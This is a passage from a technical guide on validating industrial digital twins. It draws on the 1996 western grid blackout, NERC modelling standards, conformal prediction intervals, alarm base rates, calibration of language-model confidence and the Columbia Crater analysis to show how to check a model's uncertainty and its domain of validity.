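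θ and δ can explain the same data. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) shows this with an imaginary "simple machine" that turns effort x into work. Without friction, the machine would deliver θx, where the true efficiency θ is 0.65. With friction, it delivers 0.65x/(1 + x/20). The model omits friction and uses θx.

Fitting that straight line to readings spread evenly between efforts of 0.2 and 4 gives an efficiency of about 0.56. Adding more readings in the same range shrinks the stated uncertainty around this wrong value. When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added a discrepancy term, the model's predictions became accurate within the range of the data. But the researchers recovered the true efficiency only after they supplied realistic information about the discrepancy, such as that friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort increases.

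This limits what a plant can expect from a statistical correction. If the furnace twin gets a discrepancy term that may take any shape, it can match the measured temperatures closely and still get the amount of coke wrong. The engineers have to add knowledge from other sources. Coke is absent after a thorough cleaning and normally only thickens during a run, so if the tuned thickness falls by a millimetre in a week, something else has probably changed. At the next cleaning they can measure the deposit. If they find 4 mm where the twin estimated 2 mm, the model has failed an important test even though it matched every thermocouple.

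### The blackout of August 1996

On 10 August 1996 the power grid of western North America broke into four separate islands and lost 30,390 MW of load, affecting 7.49 million customers. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the event with the models that the region's utilities used for planning. All three worked at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that operates much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest.

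At 15:42:37, a 500-kilovolt line carrying 1,300 MW sagged too close to a tree and tripped. Its power moved to other lines, overloading some of them, and voltages fell. About five minutes later two more lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary power plant began to trip one after another because their protection equipment malfunctioned. Power and voltage started to swing across the region about once every four seconds. Automatic controls raised the output of other plants to replace McNary, mostly at sites where the extra power put more stress on the same lines. Then a high-voltage direct-current link to California, which had been holding its power constant, reached the limits of its controls, and its power began to swing too. At 15:48:52, 75 seconds after the first McNary trip, the main alternating-current lines between Oregon and California separated.

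Kosterev and colleagues first reproduced the power flows before the event from control-centre measurements, so a wrong starting point can't explain why the simulation differed from what happened. They then simulated the same sequence of failures using the standard database, which the region had assembled from data supplied by individual utilities. In the simulation, the swings died away, the voltages didn't decay, the direct-current link held its power steady, and the frequency dipped by only 60% as much as it had in reality. A planner who had simulated this sequence beforehand would have concluded that the grid could survive it.

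The engineers made five changes to reproduce the event:

- They replaced a simplified two-terminal model of the direct-current link with one that had all four terminals and the main controls.
- They added the automatic controls that had raised the output of three hydroelectric plants. Simulations of this type usually leave these out.
- They stopped the large steam turbines in the model from responding immediately to the falling frequency, since the boilers of real ones may take minutes to respond.
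- They represented the voltage controls and limits of generators on the lower Columbia River, including an operator's decision to reduce one plant's support for the voltage.
- They changed how electricity demand responds to voltage, replacing a simple rule for the Northwest and Canada with a mix of motors and other loads.

The modified model came much closer to the measurements. This table gives the frequency and damping of the swings, which die away if the damping is positive and grow if it is negative.

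| Stage | Recorded | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After other plants raised their output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

At −7.62% damping, each swing is about 60% larger than the one before. In the modified model, each swing is about 50% larger, so the swings still grow towards a breakup of the grid.

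How much the match proves depends on why the engineers made each change. The first four changes represent equipment and actions that existed on the day, such as the link's four terminals, so the engineers had grounds for them besides the fit. After those changes the model still had too much damping, and the paper says the team made the fifth change, to the loads, to improve the comparison. That change was reasonable for a hot Saturday, when air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running. But the final agreement in damping is partly a result of that adjustment, so the simulation can't count as an independent test of damping.

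Electricity demand is hard to model because nobody knows exactly what is plugged in, and that uncertainty also makes demand convenient to tune. NASPI's *System Model Validation* (2013), slides from a North American group that works on synchronised grid measurements, says that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but that these models can be expected to predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail".

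The exercise was still very useful. It achieved its stated aim of identifying the mechanism of the failure, and BPA used the results to choose reinforcements for the grid. The region's utilities adopted the model changes for studies of how much power their lines could carry, but only on an interim basis, which seems appropriate for a model fitted to a single event.

### The rules now in force

According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the blackout led the western grid's coordinating council to require baseline performance tests at power plants, with updates every five years. The council used the results in model validation.

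The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for this work, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved new versions of the three main standards. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) gives 1 April 2026 as the effective date of two of them. It comes from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance. The later deadlines in the table come from *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation for the Texas regional body.

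| Standard | Main duty | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MOD-033-3 | Planning coordinators compare their system model with the real grid at least every 24 months, in steady operation and in a disturbance | In force |
| MOD-026-2 | Owners of power plants and some transmission equipment supply checked models of how it responds to disturbances | In force, but most duties fall due in April 2029 |
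| MOD-032-2 | Planners specify the data that models need, and owners supply them | Takes effect in April 2028; MOD-032-1 applies until then |

MOD-026-2 and MOD-033-3 cover the two levels that mattered in 1996, the individual machine and the whole grid. NERC's definition of validation matches the one used here, but its standards use "verification" differently, to mean checking a model's structure and constants against the equipment's design and settings documents. This is a useful extra check for an industrial twin because it can expose a constant that fits the data but doesn't match the machine.

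The rules are stricter about making the comparison than about how closely the model must match the measurements. NERC's *MOD-033-3 — Steady-State and Dynamic System Model Validation* (draft, August 2025) required each coordinator to have guidelines for identifying and resolving unacceptable differences, but set no numerical limit. It also allowed a coordinator to wait for the next suitable disturbance if none occurred within the 24 months. A refinery using this approach would have to set its own limit, such as the 12 °C for the furnace.

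The new versions address the old problem, which has recurred with different equipment. Solar farms, batteries and many wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can react within milliseconds. Texas RE (2025), the Texas regional body, reported that planning models could not replicate how these plants behaved in real events, which led to planning failures and unexpected outages. Some of the voltage and frequency thresholds in the data did not match those of the actual inverters.

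MOD-026-2 therefore requires the owners of these plants to provide much more detailed models, but it exempts older plants whose manufacturers no longer support such a model. Several grid operators objected that they couldn't assess reliability accurately without these models. NERC replied that an owner would have to stress the plant deliberately to collect the missing data, which could endanger the grid. It suggested using generic models with values from similar plants instead. FERC sided with NERC. The exemption is defensible, but a model built from similar plants has not been compared with the plant it represents, so planners should give its predictions less weight.

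## Checking the uncertainty the system reports

Validation shows engineers roughly how wrong the furnace twin has been, but an operator deciding on a proposal needs to know how wrong the next prediction could be. If the twin predicts a peak of 640 °C, the tubes will stay under their 650 °C limit if the error is no more than 5 °C, but they could exceed it if the error could reach 15 °C.

Such close cases are common, because an optimiser set to raise production will often propose the highest temperature the rules allow. Developers don't always test their models with such decisions in mind. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers commonly judge fast substitutes for slow simulations by their offline accuracy rather than by what they contribute to later decisions.

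### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Part of the error comes from random variation, called aleatoric uncertainty. Flames flicker and the composition of the oil changes, so the peak temperature varies even when every recorded condition is the same. The rest comes from lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. The engineers may not know the exact conductivity of this coke, or may have few records from days when the coke was thick.

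More measurements can reduce the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, but not the uncertainty that comes from random variation. If most of the range comes from not knowing enough about the coke, the plant can pay for an inspection. If most of it comes from variation in the flames, the plant has to steady the burners or keep a larger margin.

The reported range should include both random variation and lack of knowledge. If random variation has a standard deviation of 4 °C and lack of knowledge adds an independent 5 °C, the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 °C. The 95% range is then roughly ±12.5 °C if the errors follow a normal distribution. A twin that reports only its lack of knowledge would give ±9.8 °C, a range that contains the true temperature only about 87% of the time. The 640 °C proposal would pass under that range because its upper end would be 649.8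 °C.

### Counting hits and misses

To test coverage, engineers store each interval before the measurement arrives and later count how many intervals contain the measured value. If the twin claims 95%, about 190 of 200 intervals should do so. With 200 independent cases, chance alone can easily move the result between 92% and 98%. (Some misses may also be the instrument's fault.)

A range of 0 to 1,500 °C will always contain the true temperature but is too wide to be useful, so engineers check width as well as coverage. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) ranks methods with the Winkler score, which combines the two and is better when lower. For a 95% interval, the score equals the width if the interval contains the true value. If it doesn't, the score adds 40 times the distance by which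 the value fell outside. An interval 26 °C wide therefore scores 26 if it contains the temperature and 106 if it misses by 2 °C.

Intervals can also have the right coverage on average but be unreliable in the conditions that matter most. Suppose the furnace runs at high load for 10% of its hours. If the twin's intervals cover 98% of the other hours but only 68% of the high-load ones, overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%, or 95%. The twin passes the test even though its intervals miss in almost a third of the high-load hours, when the metal is hottest.

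Real models behave this way too. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) is about models that estimate a quantity where there is no sensor, much as the furnace twin does between thermocouples. In a test on deforming metal, intervals meant to cover 95% covered only 53% of one sample, and they were too narrow where stress was concentrated.

Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, found a similar pattern in about 1,200 batches of a chemical that the German company Merck produced over five years. Their 90% intervals covered more than 90% of batches in the middle of the quality range, but less than 90% near the upper control limit, where a batch is most likely to fail. They grouped the batches by measured result, which probably exaggerates the problem,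 since the model is more likely to have missed a batch with an extreme result. The furnace engineers would do better to group hours by something they know in advance, such as the feed rate, the estimated coke thickness or the predicted temperature.

### Building an interval from past errors

Split conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an interval. It works with any model and doesn't assume that errors follow a normal distribution. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, give the general form. For a temperature prediction, the steps are:

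1. Withhold n cases from training and tuning.
2. Calculate the absolute error of the model's prediction for each case.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the half-width, where α is the accepted share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Add the half-width to each new prediction and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

Suppose the team has withheld 199 days of peak furnace temperatures, measured by technicians with an infrared camera. For 95% coverage, α is 0.05 and 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the half-width is the 190th smallest error. If that is 13 °C, the interval for a setpoint with a predicted peak of 640 °C reaches 653 °C, which exceeds the 650 °C limit, and the plant must refuse the proposal. The highest admissible prediction is 650 − 13 = 637 °C, or 634 °C if the plant also keeps its 3 °C reserve for overshoot.

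The method relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 199 old errors and the new one is equally probable. The new error is therefore equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, and its chance of being no larger than the 190th smallest old error is 190 in 200, or 95%.

That figure is an average over all the sets of cases the team might have withheld. The coverage from any one set follows a Beta distribution, according to *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025). For 199 cases, its standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points, so an unlucky team could end up with 92% coverage.

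For overheating, only underestimates matter. If the twin's errors are symmetric, the chance that it underestimates the peak by more than 13 °C is about 2.5%, or 1 in 40, far more than the 1 in 600 in the earlier example. The team can rank the underestimates alone and choose a smaller α. But to support a probability of 1 in 600 this way, it would need at least 599 withheld cases, and the margin would equal the largest underestimate among them.

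The 199 errors also come from ordinary operation, but an optimiser tends to pick settings where the twin underestimates the heat. The 95% figure therefore applies to the optimiser's proposals only if the withheld cases were proposals chosen in the same way.

### Why plant data break the assumption

Readings from a running plant aren't exchangeable. A disturbance affects many consecutive readings, and coke thickens over months, so errors from the start of a run may be of little use for predicting errors at the end.

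Disturbances are the smaller problem if they pass quickly. Barber and Pananjady simulated errors that each shared random shocks with the previous t errors. Coverage fell below its target by an amount roughly proportional to t/n, and they proved a similar bound for a wider class of processes. The shortfall is small when the withheld cases span a period much longer than the disturbances last. If a typical furnace disturbance lasts two hours, 199 consecutive minutes of data cover less than the length of two disturbances, so they provide far less evidence than 199 daily measurements.

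Lasting changes such as coke buildup are harder to handle, but one approach is to remove the trend first. *Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins* (2025) describes a twin of a water network that uses a neural network to predict seasonal demand and treats the remaining errors as approximately exchangeable. That assumption may be reasonable, but a plant should check it by comparing coverage early and late in the record.

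Adaptive methods instead adjust the interval after each result. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) propose the rule

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (α(target) − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.05 and the researchers' choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.00475, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α by 0.00025, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

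Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run share of misses approaches the target no matter how the data change. If α starts at its target, these settings keep the share of misses after T predictions within 191/T of 5%. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point for the furnace would take 19,100 checked predictions, which means a little over two years with one check an hour, or 52 years with one infrared measurement a day. This is a worst-case bound, and in their tests on stock prices the method stayed close to its target over two-year periods.

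Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over time. If high load makes up 10% of the hours, the twin could miss in half of those hours, never miss at other times, and still meet its 5% target. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later method with bounds on coverage over shorter periods, under an extra smoothness assumption. A plant still has to check high-load hours separately. Both methods also need the true value after each prediction, which thermocouples can't provide when the peak lies between them.

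### Gaussian processes and ensembles

Many systems calculate their uncertainty in other ways. A Gaussian process assigns weights to many curves that could link the inputs to the temperature, with the most weight on those that fit the data. Its intervals widen away from the data, and how quickly they widen depends on how smooth the developers assume the curve is. An ensemble is a set of models trained slightly differently, and the spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate.

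*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (Boruah, 2026) compared such methods on 437 steel samples, with 50 random splits of the data and a coverage target of 90%. Fatigue strength is the stress a metal can withstand over many load cycles. The table gives coverage for all samples and for the quarter with the highest predicted strength.

| Method | All samples | Strongest quarter | Mean width (MPa) |
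|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 91.8% | 75.8% | 98 |
| Split conformal, scaled by predicted difficulty | 90.6% | 87.2% | 95 |
| Split conformal, separate for each quarter | 93.0% | 93.5% | 107 |
| Gaussian process | 88.7% | 73.9% | 73 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 65.0% | Not tested | 46 |

The ensemble did badly because its spread reflected only uncertainty about the average strength and left out random variation. The Gaussian process and ordinary split conformal prediction came close to the target overall, but both failed for the strongest steels, where errors were about 2.7 times as widely scattered as elsewhere.

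Calibrating each quarter separately solved this by doubling the width for the strongest steels to about 200 MPa, but it left only about 22 withheld samples per quarter. At 95% coverage, a group needs at least 19 withheld samples, and with exactly 19 the half-width is the largest of their errors. If only 12 of the furnace's 199 measurements came from days with thick coke, the method couldn't give a finite interval for those days. The plant would have to collect more measurements or refuse proposals when the coke is thick.

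Boruah tested the methods on random splits, so the test samples came from the same population as the training data. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including data from a power plant and aircraft engines. On ordinary test data, the conformal methods' intervals covered the true value in at least 94.6% of cases in every dataset, against a target of 95%. They then tested conditions missing from the training data, such as the power plant's hottest hours or a new type of engine fault. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval, and none was consistently better than the rest. The twelfth, a weighted conformal method, gave no interval in 85% of these cases on average. This may be the right response for a furnace recommender, since the plant can keep its current setpoint.

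Prediction intervals don't reliably widen enough to warn that they have stopped covering the true values. Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026) report in *SteelAgent* that 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel covered 91.0% of cases after a random split, but only 37.6% when the test data came from a source absent from training. The average width grew by only 9%, from 378 to 412 MPa. Coverage can also weaken as predictions extend further ahead. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026), ensembles that predicted several simulated systems had too little coverage, and the shortfall grew with time. A coverage test on predictions one hour ahead therefore can't justify a decision that depends on predictions for next week.

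Testing the chosen method under the conditions of use therefore matters more than which of these methods is chosen. The methods also work well together. Engineers can keep the varying width of a Gaussian process's intervals and correct their scale using errors on withheld data, as one method in the study by Lawal and colleagues does.

### Alarms and failure predictions

A system that warns of faults gives a yes or no, or a probability, so interval coverage isn't the right test. Suppose a detector catches 95% of faults (its sensitivity) and gives a false alarm in 2% of healthy cases, and there is a fault in 1 of 500 cases. Among 50,000 cases there are 100 faults, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also gives 998 false alarms in the 49,900 healthy cases. Only 95 of the 1,093 alarms are real, or about 8.7%. In general,

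share of alarms that are real = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of cases with a fault. Perfect sensitivity would raise the result only to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.19%. Overall accuracy is no help in judging such a detector, because one that never gives an alarm is right in 99.8% of cases.

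An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. When this one goes off, the probability of a fault rises from 0.2% to 8.7%. If catching a fault saves €50,000, acting on an alarm saves about €4,350 on average, which justifies an inspection costing €1,000 but not a shutdown costing €20,000.

A supplier should also explain what counts as a case. If the detector makes a new decision every minute, a 2% false-alarm rate means about 29 minutes of false alarms a day on each machine. The sensitivity may be estimated from very few faults. If a detector catches all 20 faults in a test, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity is above 86%.

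The rule for raising an alarm can greatly change how many bad batches a system catches. For chemical batches at Merck, Gao and colleagues caught only 1.9% of those that later proved to be out of control when they flagged just the batches whose predicted value was outside the control limits. They caught over 80% when they flagged every batch whose 90% interval crossed a limit. Intervals also cross the limits for some good batches, so a plant would need to know the false-alarm rate before adopting this second rule.

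If a system gives a probability of failure, engineers group similar predictions and compare them with what happened. About 10% of the cases given a 10% probability should fail. A good interval doesn't guarantee that probabilities calculated from it will pass this check. SteelAgent converts an interval into the probability that a steel meets its specification by assuming normally distributed errors. Volkov and colleagues say that this probability needs checking against real passes and failures before anyone uses it to qualify a steel.

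### Confidence stated in words

SteelAgent also uses a language model to choose its calculation tools and explain their results. An operator who asks such a system how sure it is may get the answer "about 90%". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this answer is more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right.

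Recent measurements partly support this view. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. For the 87 that remained after an audit, its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it resolved only 9, or 10.3%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351. Lower scores are better, and stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

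The model's ratings were still somewhat informative. It resolved 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A plant could use such ratings to decide which proposals an engineer should examine first, but not as probabilities. The gap between ratings and results may be a different size for furnaces, because the model chose problems that looked solvable to it, which favours those whose difficulty it underestimates.

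A more accurate model doesn't necessarily report its uncertainty more reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one wasn't the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline, despite reasonable accuracy. The confidence stated by small models, which a plant might prefer to run on its own computers, can be even less informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

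The plant can test these statements of confidence the same way it tests failure probabilities. It defines in advance what counts as a correct recommendation, records the confidence stated with each one, and later counts how many were correct. If 35 of 50 recommendations with a stated confidence of 90% prove correct, operators should read "90%" as roughly 70%, as long as the model, its instructions and the type of question stay the same. Phrases such as "very likely" need the same test. For the furnace temperature, a simpler solution is for the language model to display the tested interval from the twin, while ordinary software checks that the model has copied the numbers correctly.

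## Establishing where the model applies

The furnace twin's intervals come from errors measured at feed rates of 80 to 110 t/h. If a manager wants to run at 120 t/h, the software will still calculate a fuel setpoint, with an interval that may look no different from the others. Engineers therefore have to establish the domain of validation, the range and combinations of conditions in which they have compared the model with measurements. They also have to make sure nobody leaves this domain without noticing. Writing the limits down isn't enough, as NASA learned from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

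### The foam strike on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 80 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 800 km/h. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day. Engineers from NASA and its contractors then had a week to work out whether the damage could let hot gas into the wing during re-entry.

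To estimate the damage to the heat-resistant tiles, an analyst at Boeing used a formula called Crater. Engineers had written the first version in 1966 for impacts by micrometeoroids and later adapted it to shuttle tiles. NASA normally used it on launch days to assess small pieces of ice. The formula is

depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρ_tile^(1/6))

where L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the projectile, V is the part of its speed directed into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρ_tile are the strength and density of the tile. The number 0.0195 came from experiments, in which the largest projectiles had a volume of 3 cubic inches (about 50 cm³). Nobody had tested larger pieces, because engineers didn't believe that such debris could ever hit the shuttle.

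| Quantity | Tests or stated limits | Columbia analysis | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | No |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches | No |
| Length | Up to 1 inch | About 20 inches | No |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 | Yes |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 | Yes |
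| Tile material | One type | That type and a denser one | Partly |

The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*, published soon after the accident, gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the largest test piece. That matches the larger of the two estimates engineers used during the flight. The accident investigators later settled on about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the largest test piece.

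The formula still gives a result at this size. If the ratio of length to diameter stays the same, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter, so a 6-inch projectile should make a hole three times as deep as a 2-inch one. The tests couldn't show whether real foam behaves that way.

Crater predicted that the foam might have penetrated more than three inches where the tile was less than two inches thick, according to the Los Angeles Times. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in the small tests and because it left out the tile's stronger lower layer, which they assumed would stop the foam. But nobody had tested either argument with a piece of foam this large. A tendency to overestimate that is found in validation tests may disappear or reverse outside the tested conditions. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford risk specialist who had studied tile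 damage, told the newspaper that Boeing had based its view of Crater on very few samples.

Crater's alarming result may still have been wrong. The model was being used so far outside its tests that it could have overestimated or underestimated the damage, so the sensible response was to look at the wing. The engineers wanted to, but three separate requests for images of the shuttle in orbit failed.

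Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* places the fatal damage in the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, not in the tiles that Crater assessed. Engineers had assessed these panels with a similar formula, based on 1984 tests with small cylinders of ice. The formula predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in the one scenario where the foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that the foam wouldn't penetrate at that angle because it is less dense than ice. They did no other analysis of the panels. In tests after the accident, foam caused damage ranging from cracks to a 16-by-17-inch hole.

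On 24 January the team briefed the manager of the engineering support room. Its analysis did not show a threat to the flight, but the engineers stressed that they didn't know exactly where the foam had hit and that it was hundreds of times larger than the test pieces. An hour later, the manager summarised the work orally for the mission's managers, without the team's charts. He called Crater the official evaluation tool and said the size, location and angle of the strike were very uncertain, but he did not say that Crater was being used far outside its test data. The chair asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and he agreed. The minutes did not mention the foam strike. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

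The board that investigated the accident found that nobody had fully presented the assumptions and their uncertainties to the managers, according to Spaceflight Now. It also found that managers had required engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, instead of requiring proof that the shuttle was safe. The burden of proof matters a great deal when a model is used outside its domain, because its results can't prove either danger or safety.

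NASA originally developed its modelling standard in response to a 2004 report, *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence*, and also considered the findings on Columbia (NASA, 2024, foreword). In *NASA M&S Standard* (2010), a presentation about the project, the agency's chief engineer also points to NASA's growing reliance on models.

### Why separate ranges aren't enough

NASA defines the domain of validation as the region that encloses all sets of inputs for which the model compares favourably with measurements or another accepted reference. Conditions in which the model failed the comparison are therefore outside the domain. One good comparison validates only a single point, so the test cases have to cover the conditions of use. NASA's list of these conditions includes normal, abnormal and emergency operation and the transitions between them. For the furnace, that means steady running, start-ups,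 the loss of a burner and the switch from one oil to another.

NASA separately defines a model's limits as the broadest bounds within which it still produces results. The furnace twin may calculate a temperature at 120 t/h without an error message, but this shows only that the software runs at that rate.

Suppliers often describe the domain with a minimum and maximum for each variable, but these ranges can miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose a furnace's feed rate averages 95 t/h with a standard deviation of 6 t/h, and its fuel flow has a standard deviation of 6% of its average. The two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One day the fuel flow is 9% above average while the feed rate is only 86 t/h. Each value is ordinary by itself, at 1.5 standard deviations from its average. Together they mean more heat than usual and less oil to carry it away, and the plant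 has almost certainly never run like that.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual such a combination is. For two variables,

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the numbers of standard deviations from the average and r is the correlation. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and r = 0.9, D² is 8.55/0.19 = 45, so D is about 6.7. If the data follow a normal distribution, only about 1 record in 6 billion would be this far out. If both variables were 1.5 standard deviations above average, D would be about 1.5, and almost a third of all records would be further out.

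Giving a separate range for each variable describes the data less accurately as the number of variables grows, even when the variables are uncorrelated. If data on two variables fill a circle, they cover 79% of the square drawn around it. If data on ten variables fill a ten-dimensional ball, they cover only about 0.25% of the box around it. A supplier that lists ten ranges could therefore be claiming that the model applies in a domain where almost all the conditions are untested.

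### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the data, like an elastic band stretched around pins on a board. It excludes the case of high fuel and low feed, but it includes any gap in the middle of the data. For example, if the refinery has run a light oil and a heavy oil but never a blend, a half-and-half blend may well lie inside the hull. A single faulty reading can also stretch the hull a long way.

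With many variables, the hull has the opposite problem and rejects almost everything. By Wendel's theorem, if the data are spread symmetrically around a centre, the hull needs twice as many independent records as variables to have at least a 50% chance of containing that centre. For a unit with 930 sensors, like the one ENEOS runs at Kawasaki, that means 1,860 independent records. Hulls are therefore useful mainly for a few variables that engineers know to be important.

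The Mahalanobis distance works with more variables, but it treats the data as one oval cloud. With the two oils, the average lies between their two clouds, so the blend gets a very low distance even though nobody has tried it. The distance to the nearest past record would reveal this gap, but engineers would have to decide how many tonnes per hour count as much as a millimetre of coke, and the result depends on that choice.

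A very low distance can also indicate a fault. With 100 independent variables, normal records have Mahalanobis distances of around 10, because some readings are always a little high or low. If a data link fails and the software replaces every reading with that sensor's average, the distance falls to zero. A check that flags only large distances would miss this failure and treat the data as perfectly familiar.

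The uncertainty a Gaussian process gives for unfamiliar inputs depends on an assumed length scale, the distance over which temperatures remain closely related. A simplified case has one exact comparison at 110 t/h and a standard deviation of 20 °C before any data. At 120 t/h, a common form of the method then gives a standard deviation of about 16 °C if the length scale is 10 t/h, but only 6.5 °C if it is 30 t/h. Data from below 110 t/h can't confirm that the length scale stays the same above it. The stated standard deviation also never exceeds 20 °C, even if the furnace starts to behave completely differently. Most of the interval methods that Lawal and colleagues tested were also unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

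A learned detector often uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the record doesn't fit the patterns in the training data. The simplest version, which uses only straight-line relationships, would compress fuel and feed into one number because they usually move together. This table shows how it handles the unusual combination and a request for 120 t/h of feed with 25% more fuel than average. In that request, both variables are about 4.2 standard deviations above average. The limits for the second and third checks are set to pass 99% of normal records.

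| Check | High fuel, low feed | 120 t/h with fuel to match |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges of ±2.5 standard deviations | Passes | Fails |
| Mahalanobis distance, limit 3.0 | Fails at 6.7 | Fails at 4.3 |
| Reconstruction from one number, error limit 0.8 | Fails at 2.1 | Passes at 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect at 120 t/h because the request continues the usual pattern, no matter how far it goes. More complex networks don't fail in exactly this way, but a plant can't assume they will reconstruct unfamiliar records badly. Combining a detector with simple range checks is safer.

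Engineers can test a detector before they need it by removing every hour above 105 t/h from the training data, retraining the twin and the detector, and running both on the removed hours. A useful detector should flag most of the hours in which the twin's errors exceed the plant's limit. If it passes those hours instead, engineers have no reason to trust it at 120 t/h. A good result is only moderately reassuring, since the furnace's behavior may change more between 110 and 120 t/h than between 105 and 110.

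The twin might predict an unusual condition well, and it might be badly wrong even when every input looks normal, for example when a weak burner has led it to underestimate the coke. None of these checks can detect a change in something the plant doesn't measure, so they can only supplement the comparison with measurements.

### How far physics can take a model

A model based on physical laws is usually more likely to be accurate outside the range of its data than one that has only learned patterns, because some of those laws will still hold there. When the furnace runs at 120 t/h, for example, heat entering a tube still has to cross the steel, the coke and the oil film.

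Suppose that at 100 t/h the heat flow is 50 kW/m² and the metal is 90 °C hotter than the oil, with 44 °C of the difference due to the oil film, 16 °C to the steel and 30 °C to 3 mm of coke. With oil at 538 °C, the metal is at 628 °C. At 120 t/h the burners have to supply about 20% more heat to bring the oil to the same temperature, so the contributions of the steel and coke also rise by 20%, to 19 and 36 °C. The film's contribution rises only to 46 °C, because faster flow carries heat away more readily (for turbulent flow, the heat transfer coefficient h increases roughly with the flow rate to the power of 0.8). The metal is then 101 °C hotter than the oil, at 639 °C.

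A learned model would need data at higher feed rates to capture how the film behaves differently from the steel and coke. The formula already includes that difference, and engineers can check each part of the calculation separately and see which assumptions the extrapolation depends on.

One such assumption is that the heat stays evenly distributed. With more fuel, the flames may grow longer and touch some of the tubes. If a tube receives 20% more heat than the formula assumes, its metal is about 121 °C hotter than the oil and reaches 659 °C, above the 650 °C limit. The furnace's overall heat balance still holds because other tubes receive less heat, and conservation of energy limits only the total.

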